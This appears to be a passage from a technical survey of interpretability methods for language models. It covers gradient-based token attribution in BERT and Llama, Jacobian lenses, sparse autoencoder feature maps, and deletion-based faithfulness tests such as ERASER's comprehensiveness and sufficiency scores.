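Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, avoid cancellation by taking the norm of each matrix before they combine results from different texts. They call their method Hidden Token Attribution. The share of input token $i$ in the hidden state $h^l_j$ at position $j$ of layer $l$ is

$$c^l_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial h^l_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h^l_j/\partial x_k\rVert} ,$$

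so that the shares of all the input tokens add up to 1. They chose the norm over the dot product because they wanted the size of a token's influence, not whether it favoured some decision.

They applied the method to BERT on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, each a pair of sentences with 58 tokens on average. BERT reads the whole text at once, so each hidden state can draw on tokens from both sides. These are the results for a token's share in the hidden state at its own position:

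| Layer | Median share of the token itself | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, an equal share is 1.7%, so even in the last layer the token at a position typically accounts for about six times its equal share of the hidden state's sensitivity. But most of the sensitivity is to other tokens. This undermines a common way of reading attention, because a late-layer head that attends to the position of "cat" is attending to a state that depends on many words besides "cat".

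The other contributions come mostly from nearby words in every layer, although distant words matter more in later layers. This is an average, so single neurons can still depend on distant words, as researchers have found in Llama. One exception in BERT is the special token at the start of the text, whose state is used for classification. It draws mainly on the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, probably because part of BERT's training was to judge whether the second sentence follows the first.

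In the last layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs account for a larger share of their own states than determiners, prepositions and pronouns. This resembles the normalised LSTM ranking, but the two measure different things. A pronoun could account for a small share of its own state and still have a large effect on other positions.

Brunner and colleagues found the same patterns on two other datasets. The shares were slightly larger on one whose sentences average only 11 tokens, as one would expect when the total is divided among fewer tokens. Shares from texts of very different lengths are therefore not comparable.

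The word "share" is also a little misleading. If two tokens push a state in opposite directions, their effects cancel, but both norms still count in the denominator. A share of 10.7% therefore doesn't mean that 10.7% of the hidden state came from the token.

### Sensitivity and stored information

Despite this mixing, Brunner and colleagues could usually tell which token a hidden state belonged to. They trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same text. On texts not used to train the map, this identified 93% of the tokens from the last layer, compared with 1.7% by chance. At 30% of positions, another token influenced the hidden state more than the position's own token did. Since the method missed only 7% of tokens, it must have identified at least 23% of them despite the other token's larger influence.

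The test is easier than it may sound because the map only has to distinguish the token from about 57 others, not from the whole vocabulary. The input embedding also contains the token's position, so a hidden state that encoded only that position could pass. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer.

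The two results are compatible because a gradient measures how sensitive the hidden state is to an input, not how much information about that input the state stores. For example, a hidden state might have two units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 10c$, where $x$ comes from the token itself and $c$ from its context. The gradient norms with respect to $x$ and $c$ are 1 and 10, so the token's share is only 9%. But a linear map can still recover $x$ perfectly, because $h_1 = x$.

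Saturation can make the gap much larger. If $h = \tanh(5x)$ and $x$ is always 1 or −1, the sign of $h$ determines $x$, but the gradient at either value is only about 0.0009. Conversely, if $h = x + c$ and the context $c$ varies a lot, $x$ and $c$ each have a 50% share, but one can't work out $x$ from $h$.

In the LSTM follow-up, Verwimp and colleagues measured both quantities in a trained network. They generated sequences made of segments, each starting with a random symbol from a set of ten, followed by 15 copies of the symbol that opened the previous segment. For example, one segment might be an A and 15 B's, and the next a C and 15 A's. The network has to remember the A for 16 steps before it can predict the run of A's. A simple classifier could read the A from the memory until that run ended, about 32 steps after the A first appeared. The singular values also dropped to a low level after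 about 32 steps.

Before that, however, the singular values for the A fell, then rose again as the time to predict it approached. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the network strengthens the symbol's influence shortly before the symbol is needed. The classifier could identify the symbol throughout, so the early fall was a loss of sensitivity rather than forgetting.

Reading information out of a state also has a weakness, because the network may not use what a classifier can find. Alishahi and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers identified parts of speech quite accurately from the states of LSTMs with random weights. The study's proposed explanation was that the states still encoded the identity of nearby words. Something similar may explain part of the 93% in BERT, since each block adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The same test on a BERT with random weights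 would show how much of that figure is due to training.

Gradients can also help locate stored information. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained classifiers on the average of BERT's hidden states in a layer. They scored each token's state by its dot product with the gradient of the classifier's output, following Yuan and colleagues. For a classifier that detects whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, the states of articles and of the ending "s" had some of the highest scores.

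The ending "-s" is the same token in "books" and "reads" when BERT's vocabulary splits the word, so its embedding is the same for a plural noun and a present-tense verb. Mohebbi and colleagues found that the token's hidden states in the higher layers form two clusters, one for each use. This information must come from the context. Their scores show where a classifier can find the information, but not whether BERT uses it.

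### Single attention heads

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied Hidden Token Attribution to the output of each attention head. They measured what share of that output comes from each hidden state entering the head, and separately what share comes from each original input token. They used 1,800 examples and limited them to 64 tokens each, because Brunner and colleagues had proved that in longer texts different attention weights can produce the same output. A BERT head outputs a weighted sum of 64-dimensional vectors, one per token. When there are more vectors than dimensions, some are combinations of others, and one can shift weight between them without changing the sum.

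For the states that enter the head, the shares agreed closely with the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. A high correlation was to be expected, because if the attention weights stayed fixed, the gradient with respect to each incoming state would be its attention weight times a matrix that is the same for all of them, and the shares would match the weights exactly. Pascual and colleagues take the correlation as validation of the method, but it shows that small changes to a state affect most heads mainly through the state's content, and much less by changing where the head attends. This gives some support to the modified backward rules that treat attention weights as constant.

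The agreement did not hold for the original input tokens. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. For example, some heads in the middle layers attend almost entirely to the token that separates the two sentences. By that point the separator's state has collected information from the whole text, and the heads use that information, so attending to the separator does not mean they do nothing useful.

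Part of this drop in correlation may come from errors in the gradients. The check against attention weights covers only a single step inside one layer, while the input shares depend on gradients through up to 12 layers of normalisation and nonlinearities. Mixing is probably the main cause, since Brunner and colleagues found the same trend in the hidden states. However, they used the same kind of gradient, so a comparison with the effect of replacing input tokens would be a more independent test.

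### Decoder-only language models

BERT's mixing results hold across several datasets, but no one seems to have repeated Hidden Token Attribution on decoder-only models such as Llama. The numbers could not carry over directly, because each token in a decoder-only model receives information only from the tokens before it. The first token therefore has a 100% share in its own state in every layer, while the second shares its state with one other token and the thousandth with 999. A median over all positions would mostly reflect the length of the texts, so a study would have to report the shares separately by position.

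Other methods divide the hidden states of these models among the input tokens. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) writes the output scores as a sum of one part per input token and a remainder from the constants inside the network. It keeps the attention weights from the original pass and replaces each activation function with a local linear approximation. Hong and colleagues' method also produces one part per token. Because these parts add up to the state, they would be shares of an actual total, and comparing them with gradient shares would be a useful check on the BERT results.

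More recently, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) examined the singular values of a "detached" Jacobian in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Multiplying the input embeddings by this matrix reproduces the model's actual output. For a given text, a few singular vectors were enough to approximate the whole computation. This is consistent with the LSTM's selective memory, although the matrices differ and the detached Jacobian is computed for a single text rather than averaged.

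The closest successor to the LSTM work is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It uses the gradient of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier layer's hidden state, averaged over many texts and over later token positions. Multiplying a hidden state by this average and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the state tends to promote.

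Ostrow and colleagues show what such an average favours. For a direction $v$ in the earlier hidden state and the averaged matrix $J$,

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c .$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect's direction is across successive later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the context coherence from above. In four open language models, the singular values of the averaged matrix differed markedly from those of the individual matrices.

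They tested the formula on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. Each variable moved around a ring of eight states at its own speed. A variable that doesn't move affects all later positions in the same way, while the effects of a moving variable partly cancel. As predicted, the lens ranked the variables from slowest to fastest, in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. This is good evidence for the role of $\rho_\tau$ in a simple setting, but the variables in large language models may be less tidy.

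Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction with a large singular value can account for arbitrarily little of the variation in the model's activations. The Jacobian describes how the model responds to a step in some direction, which can change independently of how much the activations vary in that direction. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the space they identified with the lens never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The rest may contain plenty of information that a classifier could extract.

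*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular values of the averaged matrix in Gemma 2 2B to divide the hidden space into "live" directions that affect the output and "quiet" ones that don't. By the formula above, some quiet directions may have strong effects on individual texts that cancel in the average. One could check this by changing the hidden state along a quiet direction and measuring the effect on each text separately.

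## What the maps of single neurons and learned features show

A hidden unit can fire at one token because of another. Most neuron viewers colour a text by activation, which shows where the unit fires but not which tokens made it fire. Finding those tokens requires a token-to-unit map.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes a neuron that illustrates the difference. Neuron 704 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. Suppose a text mentions the "BBC", a "programme" and a "favourite", and the neuron then fires at the word "the". Colouring the text by activation marks "the", which both varieties use, but the British words before it caused the neuron to fire. Someone who saw only such colourings might easily think the neuron detects articles.

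The token where a neuron fires is sometimes also the one that causes it to fire, as with a neuron that fires at every "Texas" because of the word itself. In other cases the cause may be hundreds of tokens away.

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use "locality bias" to mean the assumption that the firing token is enough to explain a unit. Automatic descriptions of neurons usually depend on this assumption, because a language model writes them from texts with the strongly activating tokens highlighted. A token-to-unit map also has one number per token, so Arora and colleagues could have maps described in the same way. They tried this on eight groups of neurons that researchers had assembled by hand for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A second language model then had to predict the map from a description and the texts. The correlation between predicted and actual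 scores averaged 0.77 for the automatic descriptions and 0.78 for a human expert's, though the automatic ones had the advantage of being the best of 20 attempts. Among the automatic descriptions, the correlation ranged from 0.44 for the group that promotes "Austin" to 0.98 for the group for the concept of a state. Most of these maps are therefore regular enough to describe in words, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

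### How much context a neuron depends on

Arora and colleagues also measured how local such maps are in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose 128 feed-forward neurons at random from each layer and used the first 128 tokens of each of the first 1,000 documents in a collection of web text. For each neuron, they found the 20 strongest firings, considering both positive and negative activations, and computed the maps. They then calculated the fraction of the score on the preceding $k$ tokens and averaged it over the neurons in each layer.

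The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the neurons well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the score came from further back. This is a judgement based on the average fractions, with no fixed cutoff, and it doesn't mean that the neurons fired when the model received only those eight tokens.

The fractions leave out the start token because it receives most of the attribution in the later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect a connection with attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to put most of their weight on the first token. The fractions for late layers therefore describe only the smaller part of the score.

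Cutting the documents to 128 tokens removes any cause further back, so neurons may be even less local in long texts than these fractions suggest. Fractions of signed scores can also exceed 100%, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. If the nearby tokens total +3 and the distant ones −2, the nearby tokens have 300% of the sum but 60% of the summed magnitudes.

Neurons in early layers tend to respond to nearby input tokens but affect predictions at more distant positions, while neurons in late layers tend to do the reverse. For each predicted token in 100 documents, Arora and colleagues found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the score of the correct next token. More than half of the time, the top neuron in the first layer was at an earlier position than the prediction.

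### Why BERT looked more local

These results seem to conflict with the finding that context reaches BERT's hidden states mostly from nearby words, in every layer. Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish the influence of a single token from the combined influence of many. Suppose each of the eight nearest tokens has 5% of the influence on a unit, and each of 60 more distant tokens has 1%. A nearby token then has five times as much influence as a distant one, but the eight nearest together have only 40%.

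The two studies also measured different things. The BERT study used whole hidden states, which can hide the behaviour of single units. Suppose 90 units in a state depend only on the previous word and ten depend only on a distant one, with gradients of equal size. The previous word gets a 75% share, because $\sqrt{90}$ is three times $\sqrt{10}$, but that share doesn't show that ten units ignore the previous word completely.

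The choice of examples may also matter, because the BERT averages cover all positions, whereas the Llama results come from each neuron's strongest firings. A neuron may fire very strongly only when an unusual amount of context raises its activation. If so, ordinary firings of the same neurons would have more local maps.

The models and methods also differ. BERT, unlike Llama, reads the context after a token as well as before it, and its texts were shorter. The BERT study used the norm of the ordinary gradient, which includes a word's influence on the attention weights. The Llama maps use a modified gradient, which omits that influence, multiplied by the embedding. Applying both methods to the same model and texts would be the simplest way to find out how much each difference matters.

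### First-layer neurons that respond to a whole passage

Even in the first layer, some neurons depend on a broad context. Gibson found neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Small by analysing the attention heads that supply their input. In a first-layer head, one can approximately separate the attention weight on token $i$ into a factor for its position and a factor for its content:

$$A_i \approx \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_m p_m\,c(x_m)} .$$

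This approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions. The difficulty is that the denominator depends on the whole text, so each word's contribution depends on all the others. But some heads spread their attention over many tokens and respond only weakly to content. Their denominator averages over many words, so it varies little between ordinary texts.

Gibson therefore measured the denominators of six such heads on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. The heads' combined contribution to neuron $j$, before the nonlinearity, is then approximately

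$$\sum_i p_i\,C_j(x_i),$$

where $C_j(w)$ is a fixed number for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. (Gibson computed these numbers for the case where the current word is "the", halfway through the longest text the model accepts.) For these heads, this is essentially the map one would get by holding the attention weights fixed, except that one table of numbers serves for every text.

The table for neuron 704 has "UK", "favour", "centre", "programme" and "NHS" near the top, and "program", "mom", "color" and "Texas" near the bottom. The words near the bottom are negative causes, which a collection of strongly activating texts would rarely contain. The neuron didn't fire on the calibration text, so the method can find neurons whose subject never appears in that text. Other tables showed neurons for astronomy, religion and computer code.

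On 1,000 random web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual combined contribution, and it left 14% of the variance unexplained. It does worse on texts with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of". On the Bible, for instance, it consistently underestimated the contribution to the religion neuron. These figures apply only to the six heads' total. They don't test the scores of individual words or the neuron's full activation, which also depends on the current word and the other heads.

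This doesn't necessarily contradict the local first layers in Llama. Gibson selected the neurons most sensitive to the surrounding text, with a threshold set to admit at least 100 of the layer's 3,072. If there were exactly 100, a random sample of 128 neurons would contain about four of them, too few to change the layer's average much. The models also differ in how they represent position. Gibson's method has to treat position separately and doesn't yet cover Llama's scheme.

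### From a learned feature back to the tokens

The maps of different learned features have most of their computation in common. Let $e_i$ be the encoder weights of feature $i$, $p_i$ its value before the nonlinearity, and $G_t$ the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to token $t$'s embedding. Gradient times input then gives

$$s_t(p_i) = e_i\cdot(G_t x_t).$$

Forward-mode differentiation gives the vector $G_t x_t$, which doesn't depend on the feature, so mapping each additional feature at that position takes only one dot product per token. This is useful when an autoencoder has tens of thousands of features.

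*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* combines the gradients of many features in a weighted sum, for a ModernBERT model (a recent relative of BERT) trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from texts generated from clinical records. The sum would give strongly active features too much weight if the weights were gradient times activation, one of the paper's measures of importance, instead of the gradient alone. For example, a feature with a gradient of 0.1 and an activation of 10 would get a weight of 1 instead of 0.1. Dividing each importance score by the feature's activation would correct this.

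The paper's hypothesis was that working with learned features makes maps more stable, so that they change less when the input changes slightly. For plain gradient methods, the autoencoder made almost no difference. On texts from Alzheimer's patients, the instability score of gradient times activation was 5.61 without it and 5.63 with it. Stability improved with a separate network trained to combine several methods into one map, whose score fell from 5.05 to 1.62. However, that network's training objective includes stability, and a map can be stable without being correct, since a method that gave every text the same scores would be perfectly stable.

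### Trigger words from the weights alone

We can find the words that activate some features without running the model on text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring words are similar, the feature probably activates on that kind of word.

Liu and Deng decide this automatically by checking three criteria. The ten highest-scoring words should have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the top 100 scores should be concentrated on a few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a very large share of features in the earliest layers met all three criteria. The share then fell rapidly and was negligible after the first third of the model.

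This decline is expected, because the dot product follows only the direct path from the embedding to the feature. It leaves out any changes the blocks made to the token and anything other tokens contributed through attention. So the method can find a feature's trigger only when the feature fires on the same token that caused it to fire. Its success in the early layers is consistent with the local maps that Arora and colleagues found there.

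In two Gemma 2 models, the share of features whose high-scoring words were coherent fell in the middle layers but rose again towards the end. The late rise probably reflects the words that features make the model predict, rather than the words that activate them. Gemma uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, and in its autoencoders a feature's encoder and decoder vectors tend to point in similar directions. A late feature that makes the model predict "freezer" and "frozen" will therefore tend to have high scores for these words, even if different words activate it.

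Liu and Deng's checks don't establish which words activate a feature. A language model's judgments about which word lists were coherent agreed with the automatic criteria, but a coherent list may still contain the wrong words. Liu and Deng also switched off selected features and found the expected changes in the model's predictions, but this tests a feature's effect on predictions rather than what activates it. Inserting the listed words into ordinary text and checking whether the feature activates would test its triggers more directly.

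### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran an experiment of this kind on features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often look for such features by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that only responds to those words could be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

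For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They listed the tokens at which each feature had the highest average activation, then inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. In some versions they added single tokens, and in others short phrases or tokens with their usual preceding context. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and classified each feature by whichever version worked best. These are the results for the 14 combinations they tested with their three main models:

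| Effect of inserting tokens | Rise in standard deviations | Features out of 100: range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | at least 0.8 | 23–66 | 44 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 | 12 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 | 18 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55 | 26 |

Ma and colleagues report that, with three other models included, 45% to 90% of features responded to a few tokens. These percentages include features with small effects. If activations followed a normal distribution and the inserted tokens raised them by 0.2 standard deviations, a text with the tokens would have a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even with a rise of 0.8, the figure would be 71%. The large effects are good evidence that many supposed reasoning features depend partly on particular words. The small effects add little evidence, especially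 since each feature was scored on the best of several attempts.

Ma and colleagues inserted the tokens at which a feature fired, which are not necessarily the tokens that caused it to fire. For a feature like the British-English neuron, the procedure might insert "the" and find no effect, although a few British spellings could have been enough to activate the feature. Some of the features with negligible effects may therefore also depend on a few words that were not inserted. The versions with preceding context reduce this problem when the cause is close by. Token-to-unit maps would be a better source of words to insert.

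For features with negligible effects, Ma and colleagues asked another language model to guess what each one detected and to write counterexamples: non-reasoning texts that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that barely activated it. They found no genuine reasoning features among the 248 they examined. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was strict, and it would help to know how often a feature with an undisputed meaning passes it. They also note that a model could represent reasoning across many features at once, which no test of single features can rule out.

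### Features that need more context

Features that depend on more than a few words may be common. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) shortened each text that activated a feature, keeping only the token where the feature fired and the ten tokens on either side. Many features no longer fired on their shortened texts. The main experiments included only features that still fired on at least 90% of these texts and had at least 15 examples in two million tokens.

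These requirements excluded 35% of features on average in smaller autoencoders, and between 51% and 79% in larger ones trained on Gemma 2 2B. The percentages combine both requirements, so the share that failed for lack of context must be smaller. Some features may also have failed because text that starts mid-sentence is unusual input for the model. Still, a viewer that shows only a short window around the firing token may cut off the tokens that made the feature fire.

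### Features close to the cutoff

In a TopK autoencoder, where only the $k$ largest features stay active, a token can also have a much larger effect than you would expect from its score. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a feature's margin as how far its value would have to move for the feature to enter or leave the top $k$, with the other features' values held fixed.

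Suppose the cutoff is 1.00, a feature has the value 1.02, and one word contributes 0.05 to it. Removing the word lowers the value to 0.97. The map predicts a drop of 0.05, but the feature's activation falls from 1.02 to 0, and another feature takes its place. That feature may have had a value of 0.99 and an activation of 0 before the removal, so its usual map would have been empty.

Li studied such changes in attribution graphs, which use gradients to predict how a feature in one layer affects the features in the next. The graphs hold the original selection fixed, so they predict no change for any feature outside it. In five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for small language models, switching off one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared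 size. Even a 10% reduction in a feature's activation changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Li's solution is to predict the change in every feature, including those outside the selection, and then apply the TopK rule again. In one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the typical error after switching off a feature from 74% of the true change to 12%. The same approach should work for a token-to-unit map, using the word's score to predict the feature's new value, but Li's experiments changed features rather than words, so this remains to be tried.

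The jumps are partly a product of the autoencoder. In an autoencoder with a ReLU instead of the TopK rule, activations change continuously through zero, and features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Li also used the improved predictions to estimate changes in the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Their average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the original predictions and 0.237 for predicting no change. The features that switch on or off exaggerate the change in the model's hidden state, and the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct offsets the excess. So a word may switch a feature off without having an equally large effect on the model.

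### One map for one firing

As with the "not good" network, a map explains a unit's firing on only one text, and a learned feature may not fire on a similar one. Among the features that passed the shortening test, Tian and colleagues looked for ones that were easy to interpret but unreliable. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, because when people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, close to the 83% for other real examples.

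Many neurons also have several unrelated meanings. Suppose a neuron computes $h = \text{ReLU}(\ell + d - 1)$, where $\ell$ is the number of legal terms in the text and $d$ the number of DNA sequences. On a contract with three legal terms, the activation is 2, and gradient times input gives each term a score of 1. A biology paper with three DNA sequences also produces an activation of 2, with a score of 1 for each sequence. Both maps are correct, but each shows only one of the neuron's meanings, because a map can only score tokens that occur in the text. Mapping more contracts would therefore not reveal that the neuron also responds to DNA sequences.

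A neuron in Llama can also have separate meanings for positive and negative activations, because its activation is the product of two values that may differ in sign. This is a good reason to collect strong examples of both signs, as Arora and colleagues do, and to interpret the positive and negative maps separately.

*ADAG* combines maps from many texts to describe what neurons do across a set of related prompts. In one experiment, Arora and colleagues examined a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" earlier advice and asks about some leftover pills. They computed maps for 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups by which words they responded to and how they affected the output. One group responded to "ridiculous" and another to "pills". The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers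 to the original prompt. That share rose to 90% when they doubled the activations of the "ridiculous" group, and to 88% when they switched off the "pills" group.

These interventions confirm that the two groups of neurons affect the advice, but they don't test the maps, because they changed the neurons, not the words. The groups also apply only to this set of prompts. A neuron that responds to "ridiculous" here may respond to something else in a legal document.

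Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also hide a second kind of text it responds to. If legal terms raise the neuron's activation to 10 and DNA sequences raise it only to 4, the 20 strongest examples may all be contracts. Examples from several activation levels would be more likely to include both, and their saliency maps would show whether the weaker activations have different causes or just fewer legal terms.

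## Testing a map by deleting or replacing words

If a map correctly shows which words drive a hidden unit, deleting its highest-scoring words should change the unit's activation more than deleting other words. This test is hard to carry out fairly on text. Most work on deletion tests concerns maps that attribute a model's output to its input tokens, so the standard scores are defined for the output.

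### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores that later studies commonly use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's predicted class on text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens with the highest scores in the map. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

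where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model gets only those tokens. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a review is negative, 30% sure without "dull" and "lifeless", and 85% sure from these two words alone. The scores are 0.6 and 0.05.

Studies differ on whether higher or lower scores are better, so it helps to check the direction before comparing them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) defines comprehensiveness so that lower is better.

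Both scores depend on how many tokens $r$ contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and they report the same averages for random scores. These are their results for two datasets, film reviews and e-SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another:

| Map | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
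|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

Gradient scores beat random scores in every comparison, but only slightly for sufficiency on e-SNLI. LIME does best. It runs the model on many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the results, so its scores are already based on the kind of change that the test makes.

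For a hidden unit, we put its activation in place of the class probability:

$$\text{comp}_h = h(x) - h(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{suff}_h = h(x) - h(r).$$

If $r$ is a single token and we divide the first score by $h(x)$, we get the importance score of Neuron to Graph.

### Deleting words from "not good"

The small sentiment network from earlier shows how these scores behave. Its unit $h_2$ turns on when the combined count of "good" and "not" exceeds 1.5, and the output is $S = h_1 - 2h_2$, where $h_1$ counts "good".

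| Text | $h_1$ | $h_2$ before the ReLU | $h_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| no words | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either word lowers $h_2$ from 0.5 to 0. The two drops add up to 1, twice the activation, because the unit is active only when both words are present. Drops from separate deletions are therefore not shares of the activation. Each word on its own has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. If either word were enough to activate the unit fully, each would have the worst possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency.

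Deleting "good" leaves $S$ at 0, because $h_1$ stops contributing +1 and $h_2$ stops contributing −1. Someone who tested the map for $h_2$ by watching the output would wrongly conclude that "good" doesn't affect the unit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that a deletion test has to measure the same quantity that the map explains.

The order of deletion makes no difference to $h_2$ here, so no test based on rankings can distinguish one map of this unit from another. The infidelity score does better because it compares the sizes of the changes. It is in essence the average squared difference between the change a map predicts and the actual change. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to six language models alongside the deletion scores. Gradient times input predicts drops in $h_2$ of 1, 1 and 2 for deleting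 "good", "not" and both, while integrated gradients predict 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The actual drop is 0.5 each time, so the average squared error is about 0.92 for gradient times input and 0.04 for integrated gradients. For the value before the ReLU, the actual drops are 1, 1 and 2, which gradient times input predicts exactly.

### Questions reduced to one word

Real models may behave strangely on texts with words deleted. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word, as measured by gradient times input, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tried several deletion orders to find the shortest possible texts.

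One of the models tested answers questions about a paragraph. The procedure reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with a confidence of 0.91, up from 0.78. Questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. When people got the reduced questions with the full paragraphs, their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. In another task, the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average, and human accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on pairs where the hypothesis did follow.

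By the usual formula, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, meaning the model is more confident in its answer with that word alone than with the full question. This doesn't show that "did" determined the answer, because the model still had the paragraph and may have been able to guess the answer from it with almost any question. Keeping the same number of random words instead would test this. If they preserve the answer equally well, the low sufficiency isn't evidence that "did" mattered. A hidden unit that is active on most texts needs the same control, because almost any few words will keep it active.

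Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches models to make low-confidence predictions on nonsense. When they trained the models further to be less confident on reduced texts, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. So a map's score can depend on how the model was trained to handle broken text, even when the model's performance on ordinary text is much the same.

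They also found that a map can change abruptly during the test. For the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", they recomputed each word's importance after every deletion. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although they had deleted only the least important word in between. A ranking from the original text can therefore be out of date after a single deletion. Recomputing the ranking each time solves this, but then the test evaluates a series of maps rather than the one a reader would see.

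### What to put in a word's place

A word can't be faded out gradually through valid intermediate values, as a pixel can be faded to grey, and deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why such inputs are a problem even if we only care about one trained model. Suppose we train BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then score a word by subtracting the prediction for a mask token from the prediction for the word. The mask never occurred in the sentiment training, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on things like the random starting weights. The score correctly describes what this model does, but it is misleading because people expect a map to show what the model learned from its data.

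Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting the same random tokens by measuring how much accuracy fell. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two datasets. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the deleted tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to their positions. For BERT on film-review sentences, using zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same data, cutting the tokens out and closing the gap lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention.

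The fifth method averages the model's predictions over words that another language model suggests for the gaps. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how familiar the inputs are, which seems doubtful here because a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, in which case the model's changed answer may be correct.

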